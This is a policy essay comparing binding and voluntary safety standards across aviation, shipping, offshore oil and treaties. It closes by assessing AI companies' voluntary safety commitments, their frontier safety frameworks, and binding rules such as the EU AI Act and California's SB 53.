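ICAO's report on the audits also compares fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024 with the number projected if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level before 2000. Actual accidents fell well below the projection after the audits began. The comparison assumes that the rate would have stopped falling without audits, although it had already been falling for decades, and ICAO attributes part of the improvement to better technology.

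A better test would be whether a country's accident rate falls after its own score rises, but few countries have enough crashes to measure this. A single crash can change even the worldwide death toll substantially. Fatal accidents on scheduled airline flights fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people.

### Losing access to American and European airspace

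ICAO cannot fine a state with a poor score, but other countries can restrict its airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) places each country it assesses in Category 1 if the country oversees its airlines in accordance with ICAO standards, and in Category 2 if it does not. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists a lack of necessary laws, trained staff or guidance for inspectors as possible reasons for a Category 2 rating. Because the FAA assesses the country's authority rather than each airline, a well-run airline can face restrictions because of its regulator's failings.

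Airlines from a Category 2 country may generally keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. The FAA imposed this limit on Costa Rica's airlines in May 2019, as Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica's IASA Rating* (2019) reported, and on Malaysia's that November. When the FAA downgraded India, the law firm Pillsbury warned in *India's Aviation Safety Rating Downgrade* that the decision might affect contracts with aircraft manufacturers, lessors and insurers.

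The European Union goes further and bans airlines. In December 2024 its Air Safety List banned 129 airlines, 100 of them from 15 countries whose authorities did not oversee safety adequately (European Commission, *EU updates Air Safety List*, 2024). The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) quotes a European report saying that member states increasingly based their safety decisions on ICAO's audits. EUbusiness explains that if a state's failure to meet ICAO standards is the underlying problem, the state has to correct it before its airlines can leave the list.

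These measures give the standards force because a country's airlines lose revenue when its authority falls short. Suppose that proper oversight would cost a government an extra $10 million a year and that its airlines earn $50 million a year from European routes. The airlines could pay for the oversight themselves and still be far better off than under a ban, so they have good reason to press the government to act. If none of them flies to Europe or hopes to, a ban costs them little and they have less reason to press. The threat of a ban thus works on states much as fines do on firms.

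The European list shows both the strength and the limits of the sanction. According to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*, countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the list. Yet Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on it from 2006 until 2026, when the EU removed them after safety reforms (Travel Tomorrow). The EU has also made exceptions for individual airlines. By 2009 it was letting Kazakhstan's Air Astana in under restrictions while banning the country's other carriers (European Commission, 2009). This is fairer to a careful airline, but it gives what may be the country's most influential airline less reason to demand a better regulator.

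Researchers could measure the effect of the sanction by comparing audit scores in countries whose airlines depend on American or European routes with scores in similar countries whose airlines do not. If the threat matters, scores should have risen faster in the first group after the sanctions began.

### Shipping makes its audits compulsory

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, oversees binding treaties on ship safety, pollution and the training of crews. Each state must enforce them on ships that fly its flag, and has further duties over its coast and ports. In 2005 IMO's members adopted a voluntary scheme under which a state could ask for an audit of how well it met these duties. The legal status of the audit later changed, but the treaties were binding throughout.

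IMO's *Historic background* reports that 67 member states underwent voluntary audits between September 2006 and December 2015, or about seven a year. IMO's members then amended existing treaties to make the audits compulsory from January 2016. By March 2023 auditors had covered 100 of the 175 member states, and IMO expected to finish the first cycle by 2025 (IMO, 2023). IMO has announced that the cycle finished in 2026, with 168 states audited, or 94 per cent of the membership. The compulsory audits therefore covered about 16 states a year, more than twice the voluntary rate.

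The legal duty evidently led states that had not volunteered to accept audits, even though it carried no fines. Some of the increase may have other causes, such as a larger audit staff or experience gained from the voluntary audits. The members also agreed in 2009 to phase in compulsory audits, so some states may have volunteered early to prepare for them, which would have raised the voluntary figure.

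Taking part in the audits is a form of adoption, but an audited state may still neglect its ships. IMO says that the audits found recurrent problems and that it uses the results to decide where to offer technical help. A second cycle of audits begins in July 2027 and could show whether states corrected the faults found in the first.

### Binding and non-binding agreements compared

Treaties have mostly failed to achieve their aims despite being legally binding, according to the broadest study of them. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of 82 of them. As Poirier and Hoffman summarise the findings in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, treaties on trade and finance made measurable progress towards their aims, but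 those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security did not.

Outside trade and finance, only enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results, while provisions for oversight, transparency and complaints were not. This is evidence against the Convention on Nuclear Safety's reliance on reports and questions, and it supports the view that loss of airspace access matters more than an audit score. The measured effects were also larger when researchers counted from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force, which would be surprising if legal obligation is what changes behaviour.

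The synthesis covered only treaties, so it shows that making an agreement binding is often not enough, but not whether binding agreements work better than non-binding ones. States may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. The studies also measured very different things, including child labour and trade flows. A safety convention for a few dozen countries with reactors may not work like a human rights treaty.

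Trade agreements may work better because members can retaliate. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that World Trade Organization members exchange concessions, so each has an interest in the others' compliance and can bring a claim against a member that breaks its commitments. Governments have no comparable concessions to withdraw when another country mistreats its own citizens. Aviation resembles trade because a country can withhold landing rights from another country's airlines, while nuclear regulators have nothing as easy to withhold.

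Supporters of non-binding agreements argue that states promise more when a promise is not legally enforceable. Suppose states promise in a binding treaty to cut a pollutant by 20 per cent, and achieve nine-tenths of that, or 18 per cent. If they instead promised 50 per cent in a non-binding declaration and achieved half of that, compliance would be much worse, but pollution would fall further, by 25 per cent. If they achieved only a fifth of the larger target, pollution would fall by 10 per cent, and the treaty would have been the better choice.

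The Vienna Declaration is a partial example of states accepting in a non-binding text something close to what they would not accept as law. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to make its members apply the aim of preventing long-term contamination to existing plants as well as new ones. The members could not agree on the amendment in 2015 and instead adopted the non-binding declaration by consensus. But the declaration was also weaker on the disputed point, because it asked for improvements at existing plants only where these were reasonably practicable or achievable.

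Ambitiously worded standards may also change very little. The World Health Organization has a non-binding code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers from poor countries that need them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* asked informed people in four rich countries about the code's effects eleven months and four years after its adoption. Both times, most said it had led to no significant change in policy or regulation.

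States do not always avoid agreements with penalties. Bernauer, Koubi and colleagues (2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties to see which features discouraged countries from joining. They found that precise obligations discouraged countries, provisions for monitoring and enforcement did not, and offers of assistance attracted members. Negotiators may therefore not need to give up enforcement to win more signatures, although the treaties with penalties may have attracted members partly because they required less.

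## What is lost when a standard becomes binding

Negotiators sometimes keep an international agreement non-binding to get a more ambitious text. Defenders of voluntary standards for companies similarly argue that once a standard becomes law, it falls behind the technology, firms do only what it requires, and employees stop admitting mistakes. All three happen, but sometimes because of how an agency wrote or enforced the rule rather than because the rule is binding.

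### Outdated editions

When an American regulation cites a private standard, firms must comply with the cited edition until the agency amends the rule, "even if that edition is later updated, replaced, or withdrawn" (BSEE, *Regulatory Agenda*, 2025).

A regulator can take years to adopt a new edition of a binding standard. The American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 75, the offshore industry's management standard, in 1993 and revised it in 1998 and 2004. The regulator made the 2004 edition binding in 2010. In December 2019 the Institute issued a fourth edition, with more on managing risk and on human performance, and the regulator's 2025 agenda included a plan to propose adopting it. But BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), a rule that updated the citations of 40 other standards, still cites the 2004 edition. When the rule took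 effect on August 10, 2026, operators were still legally bound to that edition, more than six years after the Institute had replaced it.

Updates to other offshore standards have taken longer. Until August 2026 the regulations cited a 1997 standard for tension-leg platforms (floating platforms tethered to the seabed), although a new edition had come out in 2010. Companies and trade groups also asked BSEE to adopt newer versions of about 20 standards that it had not planned to update. BSEE refused because the public had not had a chance to comment on them. For example, the regulations still cite the 1993 edition of the standard for the pipes and valves that crews use to control a surge of pressure in a well. BSEE appears to have proposed this round of updates in November 2023, so the process took about two and a half years, and parts of the result were already out of date when it took effect.

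How much harm this does depends on what changed between editions. A careless firm can lawfully keep to the old edition when the new one is stricter, while a careful firm needs permission to use a better method that only the new edition allows. Offshore rules already address the second problem. Under a 2013 text of BSEE's rules, an operator may follow a later edition if it shows that doing so is at least as safe, and BSEE has said it will consider proposals based on the 2019 edition of Recommended Practice 75. Neither measure requires an operator to stop using the 2004 edition.

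Many firms adopt new editions without waiting for the law. BSEE expected its 2026 update to cost the industry nothing extra because companies already used the standards. But some companies did not yet meet one standard on measuring oil. BSEE accepted that suppliers could not equip everyone at once, and gave existing systems until August 2031 to comply. Still, there is much stronger evidence that citations go out of date than that outdated citations make platforms more dangerous.

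Voluntary standards can be slow to change too. Commenters told BSEE that the same measurement standard had taken more than 16 years to reach consensus. The first three editions of Recommended Practice 75 were published five and six years apart, but the fourth came fifteen years after the third. The standard's legal status may have contributed to the longer gap, since a committee has less reason to revise a standard if firms must keep following the old version. But the standard became law only six years into that gap, and the Institute had reviewed it in 2008 and left it unchanged.

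Agencies can shorten the delay in several ways. One is to update many citations at once. *Update of Revised and Reaffirmed Documents Incorporated by Reference* (2010), from BSEE's predecessor, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), brought in 21 revised editions. In 2008 MMS could also skip public comment if a new edition improved safety, or if it reflected new standard technology and imposed no undue cost. Some commenters on the latest update asked BSEE to issue one every year. BSEE agreed that current standards matter but did not commit to a timetable.

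Canada's pipeline regulations go further and cite the national pipeline standard "as amended from time to time", so each new edition becomes binding without a new regulation. This almost eliminates the delay, but it lets a private committee, which may include employees of the regulated firms, change the law. The American procedure prevents that by requiring the government to approve each edition. Long delays therefore come from requiring government approval of every change and then being slow to give it, and a standard can be made binding without them.

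An expiry date would force an agency to review its rules. In 2025 the US Department of the Interior planned to propose that future offshore regulations lapse after five years unless it renewed them, according to BSEE. But the latest update of citations took half that long, so a busy agency could lose a useful requirement by failing to renew it in time.

### Doing only what the inspector checks

Suppose the law requires Calder Chlorine, the invented firm with the neglected valve tests, to test its relief valves monthly, and an inspector checks the test log. A manager with a spare day could examine a worn pump that the rule doesn't mention, or tidy up the log. Because only the log affects the inspection, the plant may over time become very good at passing inspections while the pump gets worse.

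The offshore industry predicted something like this when it opposed a compulsory management standard. The Offshore Operators Committee and American Petroleum Institute (2009) wrote that in many cases "mandated programs quickly become paperwork exercises", and that operators who had chosen a programme were more likely to make it work. They cited a survey of finalists and winners of a safety award, who had very different programmes and attributed their success to committed managers and workers. Because the survey covered only companies with good records, it could not show whether companies with voluntary programmes did better than those with compulsory ones, or how many mediocre companies also had voluntary programmes.

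The same letter reported that offshore injury rates fell by more than 80 per cent between 1996 and 2008, while the standard was voluntary. The figures came from the regulator's optional survey, so they may leave out the operators with the worst injury records. They also don't show how far the rate would have fallen under a compulsory standard.

There is better evidence that firms aim at whatever the regulator measures. A firm can then satisfy the official measure without solving the problem behind it, which the National Academies compare to "teaching to the test". In an extreme and illegal case, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test was running. On the road, the cars emitted far more than the limit.

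However, firms also do the minimum under voluntary standards. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had signed up to its codes, but most of the plants that campaigners telephoned could not or would not answer basic questions about them. Firms also sometimes do better than the law requires. Under pressure from their industry body, American nuclear plants kept every worker's annual radiation dose below 3 rem when the law allowed 5. Whether a firm does only what is checked therefore seems to depend more on how it is checked, and on who else is pressing it, than on whether the standard is law.

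Critics also claim that standards committees write weaker text when they expect it to become law. An engineer might recommend an annual overhaul as good practice, but object if his employer could be fined for missing one. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill heard a similar complaint from industry officials, who said that the American Petroleum Institute's standards had suffered because the Institute was also the industry's main lobbyist. One official called the standards the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily meet.

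This testimony deserves weight because it came from inside the industry, but it doesn't show that the prospect of regulation weakened any particular standard. A committee that needs broad agreement will tend to write something most members can accept, whether or not an agency later cites it. Some firms would also gain from a strict binding standard, because it would impose costs on their rivals that they already bear themselves. A much better test would be to compare successive drafts from before and after an agency announced that it would cite a standard. For now, the evidence that firms do the minimum is considerably stronger than the evidence that committees weaken their drafts.

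A regulator can also add to a weak standard. In 2013 BSEE added six requirements to those in Recommended Practice 75, including the authority to stop unsafe work and a way for workers to report unsafe conditions. To do this, a regulator must know enough to see what the committee left out.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The threat of punishment gives people a reason to hide what they did. This matters most for near misses, which often leave no wreckage or injuries for an investigator to find. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

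The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send accounts of what went wrong to the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may call the writer for details. They remove anything that would identify the people involved before adding the report to a public database.

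In return the reporter gets limited immunity, though the underlying rule stays binding. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension for anyone who reported within ten days and did not break the rule deliberately. The waiver excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years and anyone whose conduct showed a lack of competence.

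By the late 2010s the system was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year, and it has now collected more than two million. In a 1981 analysis for NASA, Charles Billings and E. S. Cheaney found that more than 70 per cent of the reports they studied involved a problem in passing information from one person to another. Accident investigators would have needed decades to collect as many cases. But the reports cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. A pilot who thinks radar caught his mistake, for example, has an extra reason to report it.

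Airlines began to run their own versions, called Aviation Safety Action Programs, in the 1990s. A committee with one member each from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA reviews each report and must agree on a response. It might send a pilot for more training, but it does not punish an honest mistake. The protection excludes crimes, drug or alcohol use, and deliberate falsification. Because the committee knows the airline and the reporter, it can get the particular fault fixed, which NASA usually can't do with an anonymous account.

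These programmes depend on employees trusting their employer as well as the regulator. In 2008 American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed after the company and the union could not agree on protection from company discipline. Immunity can also be too generous. The US Transportation Department's inspector general complained in 2009 that vague FAA guidance left the programmes open to abuse, and that the agency was getting too little information from them to spot national trends.

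Flight data monitoring can find mistakes that nobody reports. An airline downloads the data from its aircraft's recorders, and software picks out events such as landing approaches that were too fast or too steep. This catches mistakes the crew never noticed, though it cannot explain why the crew made them. In the United States the programme is voluntary, and a 2001 rule stops the FAA from using the data for enforcement except in cases of crime or deliberate wrongdoing. A mandatory programme can also protect crews from punishment. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, requires airlines to monitor flight data on aeroplanes above 27 tonnes, and its standard prohibits punitive programmes.

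Denmark offers unusually direct evidence of how fear of punishment and publicity affects reporting. Air traffic controllers already had a duty to report incidents, but doing so exposed them to both. A 2001 law kept reporting compulsory and made failure to report an offence, but it also made reports confidential and protected most reporters from penalties. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, published in 2004 by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government group, reports to the Danish air traffic service rose from 15 in the year before the new system to 980 in the year after. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the additional reports concerned less serious events.

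The 65-fold increase in Danish air traffic reports in one year is unlikely to reflect an equal increase in danger. Immunity may not explain the whole increase, because the new system was also publicized and probably encouraged reports of smaller problems. But the rise in reports of close encounters suggests that controllers had previously left most of them unreported, even though the law required them to report.

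A rise in reported errors can reflect more errors as well as more honest reporting. The FAA's count of air traffic controllers' errors rose from 1,234 in 2009 to 1,887 in 2010, after the agency introduced a confidential reporting programme for controllers. The agency attributed the rise to better reporting. The inspector general later found that errors had also increased at centres where computers had been detecting them automatically for years, so some of the rise was probably real.

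Compulsory reporting without protection for those who report tends to miss many events, even serious ones. Since 2015 American employers have had to report every amputation, and every injury that puts a worker in hospital, to OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. David Michaels, then head of the agency, estimated after the first year that employers might be failing to report half or more of these injuries. Some did not know about the rule, and others may have thought that a report would bring an inspector. Deaths are much harder to hide, so compulsory reporting works better for them than for near misses.

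Aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries, yet it has probably the largest collection of voluntarily reported mistakes. This is strong evidence that binding standards need not silence people. People keep quiet when they fear that a regulator or employer will use their own reports against them. Discussions at INPO, the nuclear industry's body, became franker after it restricted who could read its evaluations. A regulator can protect reports and still punish violations it discovers independently, although some offenders will escape a penalty they deserve.

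### Binding goals with voluntary detail

A regulator can avoid some obsolescence and box-ticking by making the goal compulsory and leaving the technical detail to voluntary standards. For example, Britain requires offshore installations to have lifeboat places for 150 per cent of their workers, according to the National Academies. That rule does not go out of date when someone designs a better lifeboat. A voluntary standard can describe one acceptable design, and an operator that prefers another can try to show that it works equally well.

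The goal still has to be specific enough to enforce. New Zealand's flexible performance standards for buildings were so vague that regulators struggled to enforce them. American pipeline regulators required operators to manage the risk of leaks but let each design its own programme. They have since added more detailed instructions, partly because some operators found the requirements ambiguous. Smaller gas pipeline companies tended to prefer specific rules because they had fewer engineers to work out an alternative.

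British and Norwegian offshore regulators have kept detailed requirements to a minimum because they worry that too much direction would discourage operators from taking responsibility for safety. They can do this partly because they employ many specialists. According to the National Academies, both have relatively large workforces to oversee fewer than 500 facilities. The American offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and most of them were trained to work through checklists. A checklist is much easier to enforce than a goal, so a regulator with few experts may choose detailed rules even when it knows their faults.

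Proposals for regulating artificial intelligence face the same trade-off. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with binding high-level principles for the most advanced systems, because detailed rules could quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Governments would add more specific rules as safety practices mature. But principles take more expertise to enforce than rules do, and the paper assumes that regulators' expertise is limited. It therefore recommends that regulators and third parties watch developers closely from the start, and that governments urgently build up regulators' capacity.

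Better drafting cannot remove every drawback of making a standard binding. A government that gives the public a say in changing the law will take time to adopt a new edition, and a firm that faces penalties will always have something to gain by concealing a violation. But a regulator could update a 22-year-old citation, inspect more than paperwork and stop using a pilot's own report to punish him, all without making the standard voluntary. Standards weakened in drafting, if they are common, would be harder to fix, because an agency that relies on an industry committee for its technical knowledge may not be able to tell that the text is weak.

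## How AI companies have kept voluntary commitments, and which rules now bind them

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were supposed to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place. They were the first major promises that leading AI companies made to a government, so there has been more time to check whether companies kept them than there has been for later promises.

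### What sixteen companies could show

The companies promised to red-team their models (have people attack them to find dangers), share information about risks, and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies also promised to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. The last two of the eight commitments were to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change.

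*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the text of the commitments into 30 short excerpts and scores each company yes or no on each one. The scores are based only on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

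The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for every kind of risk listed in the commitments. They were also the only two to meet the test for sharing information with the government, which they did by giving a federal institute access to their models. No company met the test for helping citizens understand AI.

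Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but its scores for individual companies average 17.) Some of those 11 do little model development and may have few weights worth stealing. Others may have good security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves.

The scoring counted undisclosed compliance as non-compliance, although only the commitment on public reporting required companies to disclose anything. In other respects it was generous. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling such material, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92 per cent. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual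 exploitation. The 53 per cent score therefore measures what companies could document publicly, and their actual conduct may have been better or worse.

The scores also do not show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments, which would be a selection effect. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, had the six highest scores, but all six were also among the first to sign. The only other early signatory, Inflection, scored 37 per cent. There are too few companies to separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the forum or being large.

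These scores describe the companies at the end of 2024, and the leading ones have since replaced the models that the researchers assessed. The flaws in the design of the commitments will stay relevant for longer. The White House created no way to monitor what companies did, and much of the wording was too vague to check. For example, companies promised to work on "advancing privacy" without saying what that would involve. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they have done about each commitment.

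### The Seoul promise and the companies' own frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made more specific promises to governments. Each would publish a safety framework setting out which dangers it would test for, what level of risk it would treat as intolerable and what it would do if a model reached that level. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk below its own limit.

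Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Many of the others published theirs around the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 at about that time. Having a date when governments and journalists would be watching seems to have helped, as one would expect if companies keep voluntary promises to protect their reputations.

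A company that publishes a safety framework has adopted one, but the framework may commit it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent.

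Nine of the 12 companies scored zero for having a process to find dangers that nobody had yet thought of. All of them scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could check. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Most frameworks also let the company decide whether to pause, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so nobody could show that the company had broken its promise.

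Stelling and colleagues point out that a company copying the best provision in any of the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, though they accept that it may be unfair to judge a young industry by practices that older ones took decades to develop. The 54 per cent score probably overstates what the leading developers would agree to. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from a company outside the leading five, and a company with less powerful models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise.

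The researchers scored the documents and did not check what companies did. Calder Chlorine, the invented firm that skipped 50 of its 120 valve tests, would have scored well on such a scale. Conversely, an AI company might take precautions it never writes down.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks at any time. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain situations. In the August version, it dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify the authorities. Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at AI that would about double the 2020–2024 pace of AI research progress. The next version of its framework replaced this figure with "substantially accelerating". It also allowed the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little to the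 risk from competitors' models.

Neither company clearly justified these changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had found the old text unworkable or had lowered their standards. Their internal practices may not have changed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this freedom to revise as a basic defect. It rates AI companies' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six aspects of governance and "strained" on the other two. These ratings are judgements of how the commitments are designed, so they add little evidence about whether companies keep them.

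### When a promise becomes expensive

A voluntary commitment matters most when it would stop a company from doing something profitable. In 2018, after its employees protested against a military project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation. Wildeford says the change may have been justified, but notes that companies often make bold commitments when the public is watching and drop them later. The promise did last seven years, and it is hard to know how much work Google turned down in that time.

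Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing when competitors did not. The third version, issued in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and described the change as a way to avoid slowing development.

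An earlier version of the policy had used similar reasoning to say that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". Suppose that five companies are each about to train an equally dangerous model. If only one stops, it loses income and reduces the danger by at most a fifth, or by less if its customers and engineers move to the other four. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but all five companies could use it, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. As in the ten-firm example, each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, so stopping them all would take a law or an enforceable agreement.

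Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's revision with those of xAI and Google DeepMind because Anthropic published extensive reasons for it. Anthropic changed its promise openly rather than breaking it secretly, which helps outsiders judge the decision, but the commitment is still gone. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework, so its withdrawal suggests that competition can lead even a company that takes safety policy fairly seriously to drop a burdensome commitment.

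Later in 2026 Anthropic did limit access to a model, Mythos, when no law required it to. Only a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, could use it. Fortune (2026) reported on June 2 that the company had just added another 150 organisations. Anthropic presumably gave up sales by not offering the model to everyone, so companies do sometimes keep promises that cost them money.

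But fear of lawsuits or regulation may be part of why a company restricts a product, as it may have been part of why utilities bought emergency pumps after Fukushima. That spring, the White House was drafting an order on reviewing new models. Anthropic also decided for itself who could use Mythos and could change its mind at any time. Restricting one model while continuing to train others is a much smaller sacrifice than the pause it had once promised, so although the case is good evidence that a company will sometimes sacrifice something for the sake of caution, it is weak evidence that a company would make a much larger sacrifice.

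### Rules with penalties

Developers of the most powerful models now also face binding requirements in Europe and in some American states. The table lists these requirements alongside the voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026.

| Rule | Date | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with "systemic risk") | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
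| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditor, board review | None |

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other state laws in one respect, because it requires audits from 2028.

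The European rules combine a binding duty with a voluntary code of practice. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must comply with the EU's AI Act, and signing the code is one way to show that they do. The code works like a private standard that a regulation cites as one acceptable way to comply. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. Meta refused to sign the code when it opened for signature in 2025, but still had to meet the Act's requirements by some other means.

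California's law applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They must all publish reports on their models and tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework, review it every year and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

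California can fine these large developers for violating their own frameworks, which makes each company's private standard binding on that company alone. This resembles incorporation by reference, except that the company writes the text and can amend it if it publishes any major change within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A company that promises tests "as appropriate", rather than monthly, probably can't be caught skipping one, so the law gives companies a reason to write vaguely. xAI replaced "would" with "may" a month before California's governor signed the law, but there is no evidence that the bill was the reason.

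The European Commission can impose much larger fines than California can. In the ten-firm example, a firm saved $2 million a year by skipping the precaution, so a single $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state caught it every time. For the smallest company in California's "large" category, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, though fines for several violations could add up to more. The Commission could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover as much as €600 million. Even a 1 per cent chance of that each year would be an expected loss of €6 million a year.

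California also has limited ways to discover violations. None of the law's main duties involves an inspection, so the state depends heavily on what companies report and on employees who come forward. The law protects those employees from retaliation and lets them sue over it. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the state's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In early 2026 the state's emergency office had not yet released its official system for reporting incidents and gave only contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

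Outside audits would give the state another source of information. An earlier California bill included them, but the governor vetoed it, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, left them out of SB 53. In September 2026 the state began to regulate the auditors. From 2029 anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law must register with the state. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest likely to affect their judgement. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that developers do not have to hire an auditor, although an audit may reduce their liability if their AI causes harm. The Gujarat experiment, in which auditors became more honest once factories no longer chose and paid them, suggests that independence is worth regulating, but California's rules can only affect the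 audits that someone commissions.

The governor has since moved some of these deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification bodies inside AI companies. On November 18 California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). These recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts on them.

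In December 2025, however, President Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53. That threat may discourage companies from complying, as repeated changes to the EPA's rule on chemical accidents may have done.

### The White House accord

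The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures in its own dealings with AI companies. In June 2026, apparently in response to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models, the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine models before release. A draft had proposed a 90-day review period, but PPC Land reported that the signed version cut it to 30 days after the industry objected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then praised the order. The industry's objections weakened a voluntary text, which is what critics of binding standards warn companies will do to a text they expect to become law.

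The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is one page long. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) The six signatories agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking or entering systems without permission. An internal team is to make sure these controls work, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The president described the approach as "self-policing" and the accord as "morally binding".

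CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists dates that the administration and the companies set on December 3. By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

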